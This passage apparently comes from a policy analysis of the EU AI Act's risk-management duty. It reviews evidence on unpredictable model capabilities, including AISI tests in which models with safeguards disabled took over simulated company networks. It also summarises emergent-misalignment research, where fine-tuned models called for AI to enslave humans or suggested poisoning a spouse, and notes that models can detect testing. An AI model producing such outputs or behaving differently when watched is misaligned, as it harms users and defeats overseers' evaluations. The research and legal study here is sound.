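A forecast that covers a fourfold increase in computation gives little warning. PaLM's score on Word in Context rose above chance between its two largest versions, and the largest used about ten times as much computation as the other. The forecasts also worked only in some cases, and a developer can't know beforehand whether they will work in its own.

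*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined how often scores on particular tasks follow a simple trend. It used 46 well-known tasks from an earlier study and checked whether performance improved in a straight line after the loss was suitably transformed. Performance did so on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28 (61%), larger models did worse, improved and then declined, produced very noisy scores, showed no trend, or improved suddenly. A forecaster who assumed a straight line would have been wrong on all 28, though only some of them involved sudden jumps.

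Details that seem harmless also changed the trends. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research teams had used, and found that performance on three of them scaled differently in the two studies. On a common-sense test, one team's scores rose and fell with scale, while the other team, which used more answer choices per question, found a clean curve. On another test, one team's models covered too narrow a range for the trend to show. All the data came from two projects, and Lourie and colleagues expect that better methods may overcome some of the problems. They advise confirming that a trend exists for the particular task and set-up before relying on it.

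Work from 2026 has not settled how predictable capabilities are as models are scaled up. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that task scores often follow simple power laws in controlled settings, but that scaling laws have generally been much noisier for tasks than for loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) lists the methods researchers have tried, such as more flexible formulas and predictions that use loss as an intermediate step, and concludes that reliable prediction is still a challenge. *Small-Scale Experiments* (August 2026) reports that carefully chosen measures reduce the irregularities but do not eliminate them.

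*Small-Scale Experiments* also describes a finding that two models that learn from the same data and reach the same loss have the same abilities, even if their sizes and designs differ. This explains how loss can be predictable when abilities are not. A developer may know what loss its next model will reach, and that every model trained on the same data to that loss would have the same abilities, but not know what those abilities are until someone trains the first such model.

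### Trends across generations of models

A forecaster can also look at how much each generation of models improves on the last, without considering how developers made them. These trends combine the effects of scale with gains from better data, further training and better tools, so it is hard to tell from them what caused an improvement. But they cover everything that goes into a new release, and the start-up's supplier will deliver the whole release.

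METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, publishes the best-known trend of this kind. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains its method. METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays human experts to do most of them to measure how long they take. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to how long the task takes a human expert. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human task time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon means that the agent would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours, however long the agent needs.

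Since 2019 this horizon has doubled about every 196 days, according to METR (2026). For models released since 2023, METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days, which fell to 131 days when it added longer tasks in January 2026. That revision raises the implied growth over a year from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, METR's original report had already suggested that progress sped up in 2024, but based on only six data points.

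*I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes how the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra tested this kind of extrapolation with a public forecast. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case the faster recent trend was real, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra did not take the exact figure literally, because METR has few tasks that long and often has to guess how long they would take a person.

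In May 2026 METR added a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so they could not show when a model reached Cotra's 24 hours. The most capable models, whose abilities a provider most needs to foresee, are also the first to exceed what the tests can measure.

A trend in average performance also does not show which tasks a model can do. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew the horizon in advance could have predicted the overall success rate, but not which tasks GPT-5 would succeed or fail on.

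### The 2026 cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tracks how well models can attack computer systems. For short, self-contained attack tasks, it estimates a horizon like METR's, but at 80% reliability. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. Leaving out any single model kept the second estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but this check only showed that the past models fit a consistent trend, and could not show whether later models would follow it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

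AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to break into and take over from start to finish. It directs the model to attack and gives it access to the network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete success in April 2026, on a range with 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The table shows the results from then until December:

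| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones (weakly defended) | Claude Opus 4.6 | None |
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
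| December | Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The April results illustrate Schaeffer and colleagues' argument. Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones but completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, while Mythos Preview averaged 22. A forecaster who counted steps would have seen Opus 4.6's partial progress, which a count of complete attacks would have missed.

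The formula for long tasks also fits the results fairly well. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, Mythos Preview's three successes in ten would imply a success rate of 96.3% per step. At that rate, an attempt would get through about 18 steps on average before the first failure or the end of the range, which is not far from the 22 AISI observed. The newer version's six successes in ten would imply 98.4% per step. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could be luck. But the older version had never completed Cooling Tower, and AISI warns that its estimates can change noticeably with a later version of the same model.

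AISI spent five months creating Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as an enterprise network with no deliberately planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

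AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. The network also had no active defenders, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Twelve successes in twelve runs are statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 78%. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol remains despite these limitations.

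### Direction, timing and size

In April 2026 a forecaster could have confidently predicted the direction of these results. AISI wrote that month that future models would be more capable, and that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish the best models, so it planned harder ranges.

Predicting the timing was much harder. Suppose a forecaster thought that a model would need ten times the current time horizon to break into a hardened network. That takes about 3.3 doublings, or 27 months at AISI's November estimate of the doubling time and 16 months at its February estimate. Three months of new data would have moved the forecast date by almost a year. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the hardened network in tests that AISI ran from 10 to 13 November, about seven months after the April results. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote of Zero Energy: "We expected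 this range to hold for a lot longer." Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) also reports that the speed of progress surprised AISI. Few organisations had better information, since AISI had tested successive models for three years and had designed the range.

The size of the change depends on the test as well as the model. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt that finished. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the average success rate on the company's own simulated attacks rose from 27% to 59% between the same two models. In a separate set of challenges on real software and hardware, success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, and neither model solved any in the most difficult group. A forecaster who expected a large improvement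 in hacking would have been right on nearly all of these tests, but could not have used one test's result to predict another's.

Hacking is also among the abilities researchers measure most closely. No institute publishes a doubling time for how well models infer pregnancy from a CV, so the start-up has no trend to extrapolate. It can reasonably expect its supplier's next model to infer more from a text than the current one, which is a good reason to repeat its tests when the model changes. But it can't predict from this which inferences the new model will make.

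## Capabilities added by fine-tuning, tools and more computation

A finished model has no single fixed level of capability, because its test scores also depend on the prompt, the tools and the amount of computation used.

Further training changes the model itself. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates two effects it can have. It may make the model more reliable at something it already did occasionally, or it may let the model do something it could not do before. A provider that has to foresee risks can find traces of an occasional ability by sampling enough answers before release, but no test of the original model will reveal an ability that a customer's training creates later.

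### Compute-equivalent gain

Prompts, tools and fine-tuning help with different tasks, which makes their benefits hard to compare. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts these benefits into a single unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training computation would have to increase to produce the same improvement. If a model trained with computation C and given the enhancement scores the same as a model trained with C′ without it, the gain is C′/C.

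One of their examples is Toolformer, a small model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On some questions about facts, arithmetic and dates it beat GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained with about 20 times as much computation. The gain on those questions was therefore more than 20. The table gives this and other estimates from 2023:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost per answer |
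|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| A prompt to think step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| Toolformer's tools | Over 20 on some tests | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| A scaffold that plans, remembers and retries | Over 10 on short programming problems | None | About 80 times higher |
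| Generating 100 answers and picking the best with a second model | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results instead of running experiments, and they had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains are also narrow. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow instructions, the gain was over 3,900 for that skill but zero on many other language tests. All the models are long obsolete, and developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools before release. Some of the improvements that counted as later gains in 2023 are therefore already in the product when it goes on sale.

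The low cost of fine-tuning may matter more than the capabilities it adds. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training computation, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computation that trained GPT-4, and 0.01% of that is $5,000. Almost any company can afford $5,000, including the great majority that could not afford the original training.

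Prompting needs no training. Davidson and colleagues observed that enhancements often work only once a model is large enough. A prompt that does nothing for this year's model may therefore work on next year's, and a provider that doesn't test it again would miss the change.

### Scaffolding and tools

In December 2025, a Princeton research group revised a result it had published a week earlier on CORE-Bench, its test of whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% with the group's own scaffold. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the same model scored 78% when the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming. The score rose to 95% after the group corrected some grading errors.

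The new scaffold did not help every model:

| Model | Group's own scaffold | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Someone who had tried both scaffolds on Opus 4.1 would have concluded that the group's own was better, and would have badly underestimated Opus 4.5 as a result. The group was surprised and could only guess at the reason. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or detailed instructions that helped weaker models may have held back a stronger one. Higher spending doesn't explain the better result, because the 78% run cost $87, just over half as much as the 42% run, according to the group's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*. Each score comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

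METR looked for the same effect on its own tasks and did not find it. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared its standard scaffolds with Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, and with OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5. When METR resampled its data many times, Claude Code came out ahead of the standard scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, which is a coin toss. Codex came out ahead in 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the result. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which developers count a model's reading and writing.)

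According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR reported a different result in 2024, finding that elicitation made more difference than the model version on certain agent tasks. The most likely explanation for the conflict is that a new scaffold helps a lot when the old one suits the model badly and very little when the old one is already good. A provider that has tried only one scaffold can't tell which situation it is in.

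The benefit of scaffolding can also depend on how much computation the model is given. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks, comparing reasoning alone with a loop that let the model revise its work after feedback. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the loop solved 57.8% and reasoning alone solved 60%. With 5,000 tokens, the loop solved 93.3% and reasoning alone solved 73.3%.

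### More computation per answer

A model can use more computation without new training by writing more before it answers or taking more steps with its tools. Testers usually limit this computation to save money. In March 2026 AISI and Irregular raised their limits on hacking tasks far above the usual level. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the higher limit cost about $10 on average.

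Success rates rose by roughly the same number of points each time the budget doubled. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same pattern on AISI's simulated networks, with no sign of levelling off. Each further gain of the same size therefore requires a larger increase in budget than the last, and a test that stops while the score is still rising measures only the minimum a model can do.

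The effect is much weaker in some fields. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger budgets than testers normally use. The gains in the table are averages across the models, in percentage points except for HealthBench, which has its own points scale:

| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Gain |
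|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software tests are small partly because the comparison starts from the large budgets testers already allow there. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which draws on the same research, reports a gain of about 25% on those tests between 1 million and 10 million tokens. HealthBench scores, by contrast, barely changed even though the budget grew more than 600-fold. AISI suspects that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, and least where it gets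 no useful feedback. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems.

Even in hacking, the benefit of more computation depends on the model. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that a much larger budget gave one unnamed model negligible gains on a standard set of hacking tasks. AISI found that older models tended to get stuck early, while models released since November 2025 could use 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Results from older models therefore didn't reliably predict whether more computation would help newer ones.

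These results also change the trends in the previous section. AISI had estimated its cyber time horizons with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. At that cap, the best models could reliably complete hacking tasks that take a person about 2 hours; with 50 million tokens, they could reliably complete tasks that take about 14 hours. For models released over the past year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so a horizon that seemed to double every five months would have doubled about every three. No model completed AISI's 20-hour simulated attack, The Last Ones, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

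### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to spend more computation is to try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model succeeds at a task in 2% of attempts, a tester who tries ten times has an 82% chance of seeing no success. A user who tries 100 times has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once, and would spend $1,000 at $10 an attempt.

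The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is often untrue in practice. Suppose a model scores 2% on a set of 50 tasks because it always solves one and never solves the others. A hundred attempts at each task would still solve only one. In *Interaction Scaling*, choosing the best of several separate attempts solved about 80% of the programming tasks, and a budget five times larger did not improve on this because further attempts kept failing on the same tasks.

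It also assumes that the user can recognise a success and that a failure does no harm. Someone trying to break into a computer can tell when they are in, although a failed attempt may alert the owner. An employer who asks a model a hundred times whether an applicant is pregnant gets a hundred guesses but cannot tell which are right. McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated attempts help more when each answer is reliably checked. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model submit further answers raised its success rate by 25.2 points if the software told it whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points if not. The attempts were not independent, because the model could see its earlier answers.

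A model that succeeds at a task in 2% of attempts is awkward for a provider, because it usually fails but a patient user who can check the results can still get the task done.

### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test shows a model can do and what later users obtain from it. AISI's jump from 2 hours to 14 measures this gap for one field and one kind of change. The CORE-Bench revision is another measurement, in which someone outside the group obtained the higher figure within about a week of publication.

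Some gaps come from mistakes in testing. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined the software that runs several cybersecurity tests. One test limited answers to five tokens, but the service hosting GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so every request failed. The model scored 0.3% only because letters in the error messages happened to match some of the right answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. In another test, the software cut off Qwen3.6 at its first line break, before it had reached an answer. Correcting this and related settings raised its score by 85.9 points. Reading a handful of the outputs would have revealed these problems. In the CORE-Bench revision, by contrast, the test ran as its designers intended, and looking for a better scaffold was not an obvious step.

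Stronger models also expose faults in a benchmark's grading that weaker models never triggered. When the Princeton group created CORE-Bench, the best agents scored about 20%. Opus 4.5 later solved some tasks by correct methods that the group had not expected, and the automatic grading marked those solutions wrong. The group discovered this only by checking the answers by hand.

Users have some lasting advantages over those who test a model before release. A provider testing a model's capabilities has to try many tasks several times each. At $10 an attempt, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks cost $10,000, and the provider has to pay again for each additional scaffold it compares. A user only has to pay for attempts at the one task they care about. Users also have more time, and computation gets cheaper after release, so a budget that was unusually large during testing may be ordinary two years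 later.

McFadyen and colleagues expect tests with a fixed budget to miss more as models improve, because newer models make better use of additional computation. They and AISI recommend reporting how a score changes with the budget instead of a single number. A provider can then at least see whether the score was still rising when the test stopped.

Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer: taking protective measures before measured capability reaches the level considered dangerous. AISI's figures suggest how large the buffer might be. A provider worried about a model that can complete 14-hour hacking tasks would have to act when a test using 2.5 million tokens showed that the model could complete 2-hour tasks. This sevenfold ratio comes from one set of tasks and the best models of early 2026, so it is not a basis for setting a buffer for recruitment software. The Code of Practice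 has its own rules on elicitation for the most capable models.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change what a model tends to do, sometimes in areas unrelated to the training. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Jan Betley told Quanta Magazine that it was "a totally accidental finding" (*The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*, 2025).

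Betley, of the non-profit research organisation Truthful AI, and colleagues tested whether a model could describe its own habits. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. The model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100, which was fair. They then asked it to rate its alignment, meaning how well its values fit human ones, and it answered 40.

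When the team tested the model, it refused to give them a recipe for napalm. But some of its answers to harmless questions expressed a wish to kill people who were dangerous to it, called for AI to enslave humans, or suggested that a woman who was tired of her husband give him muffins containing antifreeze. The 6,000 examples contained nothing like this.

The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the team picked the smaller set afterwards because the answers were interesting, but had fixed the larger set in advance, so the lower figure is the better estimate. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never gave such answers.

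Betley and colleagues ran several comparisons to find the cause:

- Models that they trained on secure code stayed normal, so fine-tuning on code was not enough.
- Models also stayed normal if the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that these models still wrote insecure code about as often as the others.
- Models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often.
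- Training on numbers with ugly associations, such as 666 and 1488, also produced misaligned answers.
- GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the effect less often than GPT-4o, and the small GPT-4o mini showed it only when the researchers asked for code.

The most informative comparison is with the models trained to write flawed code for a security class. They did not become broadly malicious, but the models trained to give flawed code to users without telling them did. What the training examples implied about the assistant's intentions seems to have mattered more than the code.

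Emergent misalignment is a change in a model's propensities, not a new capability. GPT-4o could already write a villain's speech on request, but after the fine-tuning it sometimes wrote one for a user who had asked what to do when bored. Despite the name, the effect isn't necessarily connected with emergent capabilities. The change can matter as much to a provider as a new skill would, because testing the original model's capabilities won't reveal how the modified model tends to behave.

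### Whether experts saw it coming

Before publishing, Betley and colleagues showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, without saying which were real, and asked how surprising each would be. According to Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, these researchers found the actual results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. *On Emergent Misalignment*, which quotes Evans, also collects reactions from people who said after publication that the result was obvious.

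The survey is unusually good evidence because it was done before hindsight could affect the answers. But Evans's summary gives no numbers, and the survey measured surprise, not whether anyone had thought of the possibility unprompted. One commentator said he had predicted that tampering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. His prediction was correct, but it would not have told a company what to test for.

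### Replications and explanations

OpenAI researchers soon reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers to similar questions did not. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. The effect also appeared when the researchers trained a reasoning model by rewarding bad answers instead of showing it examples.

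They then examined GPT-4o's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks it into components that people can try to interpret. One component, which they called a toxic persona, became more active in every misaligned model. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did something similar with four openly available models. Strengthening a single component raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62%. They linked such components to web texts about villains and domination. If this explanation is right, the model acquired the malicious character in its original training, and fine-tuning only made it more active.

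Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea of a general evil persona. When they rewrote the training examples from advice into code, or from code into advice, while keeping the content, misalignment fell by about half on average. The internal changes caused by bad medical advice and by insecure code also had almost nothing in common, which is hard to explain if both bring out the same persona.

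Li and colleagues argue instead that the effect is predictable. They measured the distance between 822 test prompts and the training examples inside the model before fine-tuning. The closer a prompt was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and maliciousness (−1 would be a perfect relationship). Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its later answers were.

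This is progress, but the prediction has limits. Li and colleagues averaged their scores over groups of prompts and reported results for the model layer where the relationship was strongest. Both choices make the relationship look stronger. They also started with training data they knew to be harmful, so they predicted where the damage would appear, not whether harmless-looking data would cause any. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which the recruitment start-up does not have if it rents a closed model.

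Researchers have not settled how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code. They reproduced the result in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relationship between the effect and model size across eight open models and 13 sets of training data. Other training data have stronger effects than insecure code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27% to 35% on unrelated questions for models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports data.

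Low rates of misaligned answers need more caution. *Position* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on harmless but odd tastes gave misaligned answers 5.9% and 4.5% of the time. Another team had reported 4.0% for models fine-tuned on insecure code, so a rate at that level may reflect the disturbance that any unusual training causes. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the whole effect is sensitive to superficial features of the data. Response length explained most of why a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once.

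The experiments are also more extreme than most commercial fine-tuning, because nearly all their training examples are bad. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary human-written text, it became broadly misaligned only if it had also become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. A company that trains a model on personnel files containing some discriminatory decisions therefore has reason to check the model's behaviour outside hiring, but not to assume that it has become broadly misaligned.

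### Repairs and what tests miss

Several remedies appear to work. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment from a model by fine-tuning it on about 200 good examples. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs where misalignment appeared, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill. They conclude that misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. Stopping early is useful advice for a company that tests for misalignment during its own training runs.

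Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, checked such repairs more closely. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers changed a question about what to do on a boring road trip to ask about a boring fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

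Insecure code had a larger effect. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation passed the standard test, with a misbehavior rate below 0.4%, but the rate was 22.3% when the model was told to format its answers as code. Training on 10,000 good examples after the bad ones did not fully remove the problem. GPT-4.1 models trained on the security-class examples also misbehaved when a question resembled their training, so the comparison with those examples needs the same qualification.

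A company that fine-tunes a model can use this finding because it knows its own data and can write test questions that resemble it. A start-up that buys the finished model may not know what was in the data or which questions to ask. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave with customers.

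## Which unexpected capabilities the duty reaches

Article 9 requires a provider to list its system's risks and estimate each one, although nobody can list everything a model can do. Some critics conclude that the duty is based on a mistaken view of AI. Other writers argue that providers know surprises happen and so have to plan for them.

### Risk and uncertainty

The critics start from Article 3(2), which defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm. In *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) contrast a bet on a fair die, where every possible result and its probability are known, with severe uncertainty, in which people may be able to name the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. General-purpose AI is their main example. Estimating a risk requires knowing what could go wrong, who is exposed to it and how vulnerable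 they are, and all three are hard to establish for a product with so many uses and users.

Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, traces the Act's definition of risk to legal and actuarial traditions that assume harms are foreseeable, and warns that it gives regulators false confidence about models whose effects depend on their social surroundings. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Inside the Black Box* (2025) argues that nobody can quantify a risk when the hazards are unpredictable. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, add that general-purpose AI has no specific purpose that would place it in one of the Act's risk categories. Lawmakers could have chosen a broader definition, such as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" in the international standard ISO 31000, which AEI, an American think tank,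 cites and which does not mention probability.

These critics combine two problems. The first is that a provider can sometimes name a harm but not its probability. Zanotti and colleagues give the example of a model that can write code. Anyone can anticipate people tricking it into writing malware, but nobody can say how likely this is before the model is in wide use. The second problem is that some harms haven't occurred to anyone. Zanotti and colleagues leave these "unknown unknowns" to future work.

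Article 9 still covers a risk whose probability is unknown. The provider has to identify the risk before estimating it, and an estimate can be a range. Suppose the start-up can say only that the chance that its model can detect pregnancy is between 1% and 40%. If the other two factors stay at 30% and 20%, the probability of harm is between 0.06% and 2.4% per employer. That range is very wide, but all of the width comes from uncertainty about whether the model can detect pregnancy, so the start-up can investigate that first.

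The average also doesn't show that the harm would occur at many employers or at none, because all 400 of the start-up's customers use the same model. No employer will turn anyone away because of the ability if the model lacks it, but about 80 (20% of 400) will if the model has it and the tool draws on it. A provider that looks only at the average could easily underestimate the worst case.

The recruitment tool's intended purpose reduces the uncertainty further, because the tool does one job and people have studied the harms of unfair hiring for decades. Zanotti and colleagues accept that ordinary risk assessment may work for some systems in controlled settings. Their criticism applies better to an office assistant that is high-risk because its maker advertises it for any task. For the recruitment tool, the serious problem is a harm that depends on an ability nobody has suspected.

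### Expecting the unexpected

An American court once imposed liability for a petrol explosion that a burning rat had set off, because the risk of an explosion was foreseeable even though the rat was not. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024), by Sunayana Rane, applies the same reasoning to AI. If models of a certain type are known for unexpected behaviour, then erratic behaviour is a foreseeable risk of using them, and the details of a particular accident should not matter.

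Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, develops this into a duty to investigate. Developers of closed models know that their models will sometimes behave strangely, and they have the access and computing power to find out how. Consumers have neither, and tend to assume that a model that writes like a person also thinks like one. Rane therefore wants developers to study their models' behaviour thoroughly and publish what they find.

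Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, makes a similar argument about American negligence law. In one example, a hospital lets an AI agent assign operating rooms, and a heart patient dies after the agent wrongly gives them low priority. The developer argues that nobody could have anticipated this particular failure. Abungu replies that developers choose designs that perform well but are hard to interpret, so they should not benefit from the resulting unpredictability. Abungu argues that courts should treat any personal injury from an autonomous agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable when they decide whether the developer owed a duty of care. This builds on Gabriel Weil and Maarten Herbosch, who argue that foreseeing the general type of risk or harm should be enough.

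The evidence on capabilities supports the premise. Scores on many tasks do not follow a simple trend, changing the scaffold can nearly double a score, and fine-tuning a model can change its behaviour in unrelated areas. Even the Institute for the Future of Work, which criticises the Act, calls AI "predictably unpredictable". The Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". A provider can also be confident that some surprise will occur without expecting any particular one, as in the earlier example of 200 unlikely abilities.

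But these arguments apply less well to Article 9 than they seem to. Rane is mainly concerned with companies that build models, whereas the start-up rents one and cannot examine it as closely. Abungu would relax foreseeability only when a court decides whether a developer owes a duty. The court would still examine what was foreseeable in the particular case when deciding whether the developer took enough care. The Act already imposes a duty on every provider of a high-risk system, so the open question under Article 9 is closer to whether the provider took enough care, and Abungu would not relax foreseeability there.

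### What a provider can do without predicting each ability

If knowing that capabilities can appear unexpectedly made every such capability foreseeable, the word "reasonably" would exclude nothing. The duty also needs a limit in practice because, as Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out, a provider can always take one more measure against risk.

Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, two American legal scholars, argue that liability for unforeseeable harm does not make anyone more careful, because nobody can guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu replies that liability also helps injured people obtain a remedy, but this does not help interpret Article 9, which does not provide for compensation. More usefully for Article 9, Abungu also replies that a company can take general precautions, such as choosing a more transparent model, without knowing what will go wrong.

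The start-up can foresee that its model has some abilities missing from its list. It can respond by searching for them, leaving a safety margin for those it misses, and restricting what the tool can do.

Rane's proposals for American courts suggest what a good search for unexpected capabilities includes. A developer could rebut a presumption against it by showing, among other things, that independent testers had tried the model on a representative sample of its real uses, and that the developer reviews any new use of a model it has already vetted. The start-up could hire outsiders to spend a week trying to make the tool treat equally qualified applicants differently, using real CVs and customers' settings. It could reasonably stop once further testing rarely reveals anything new, or sooner if the possible harm is slight.

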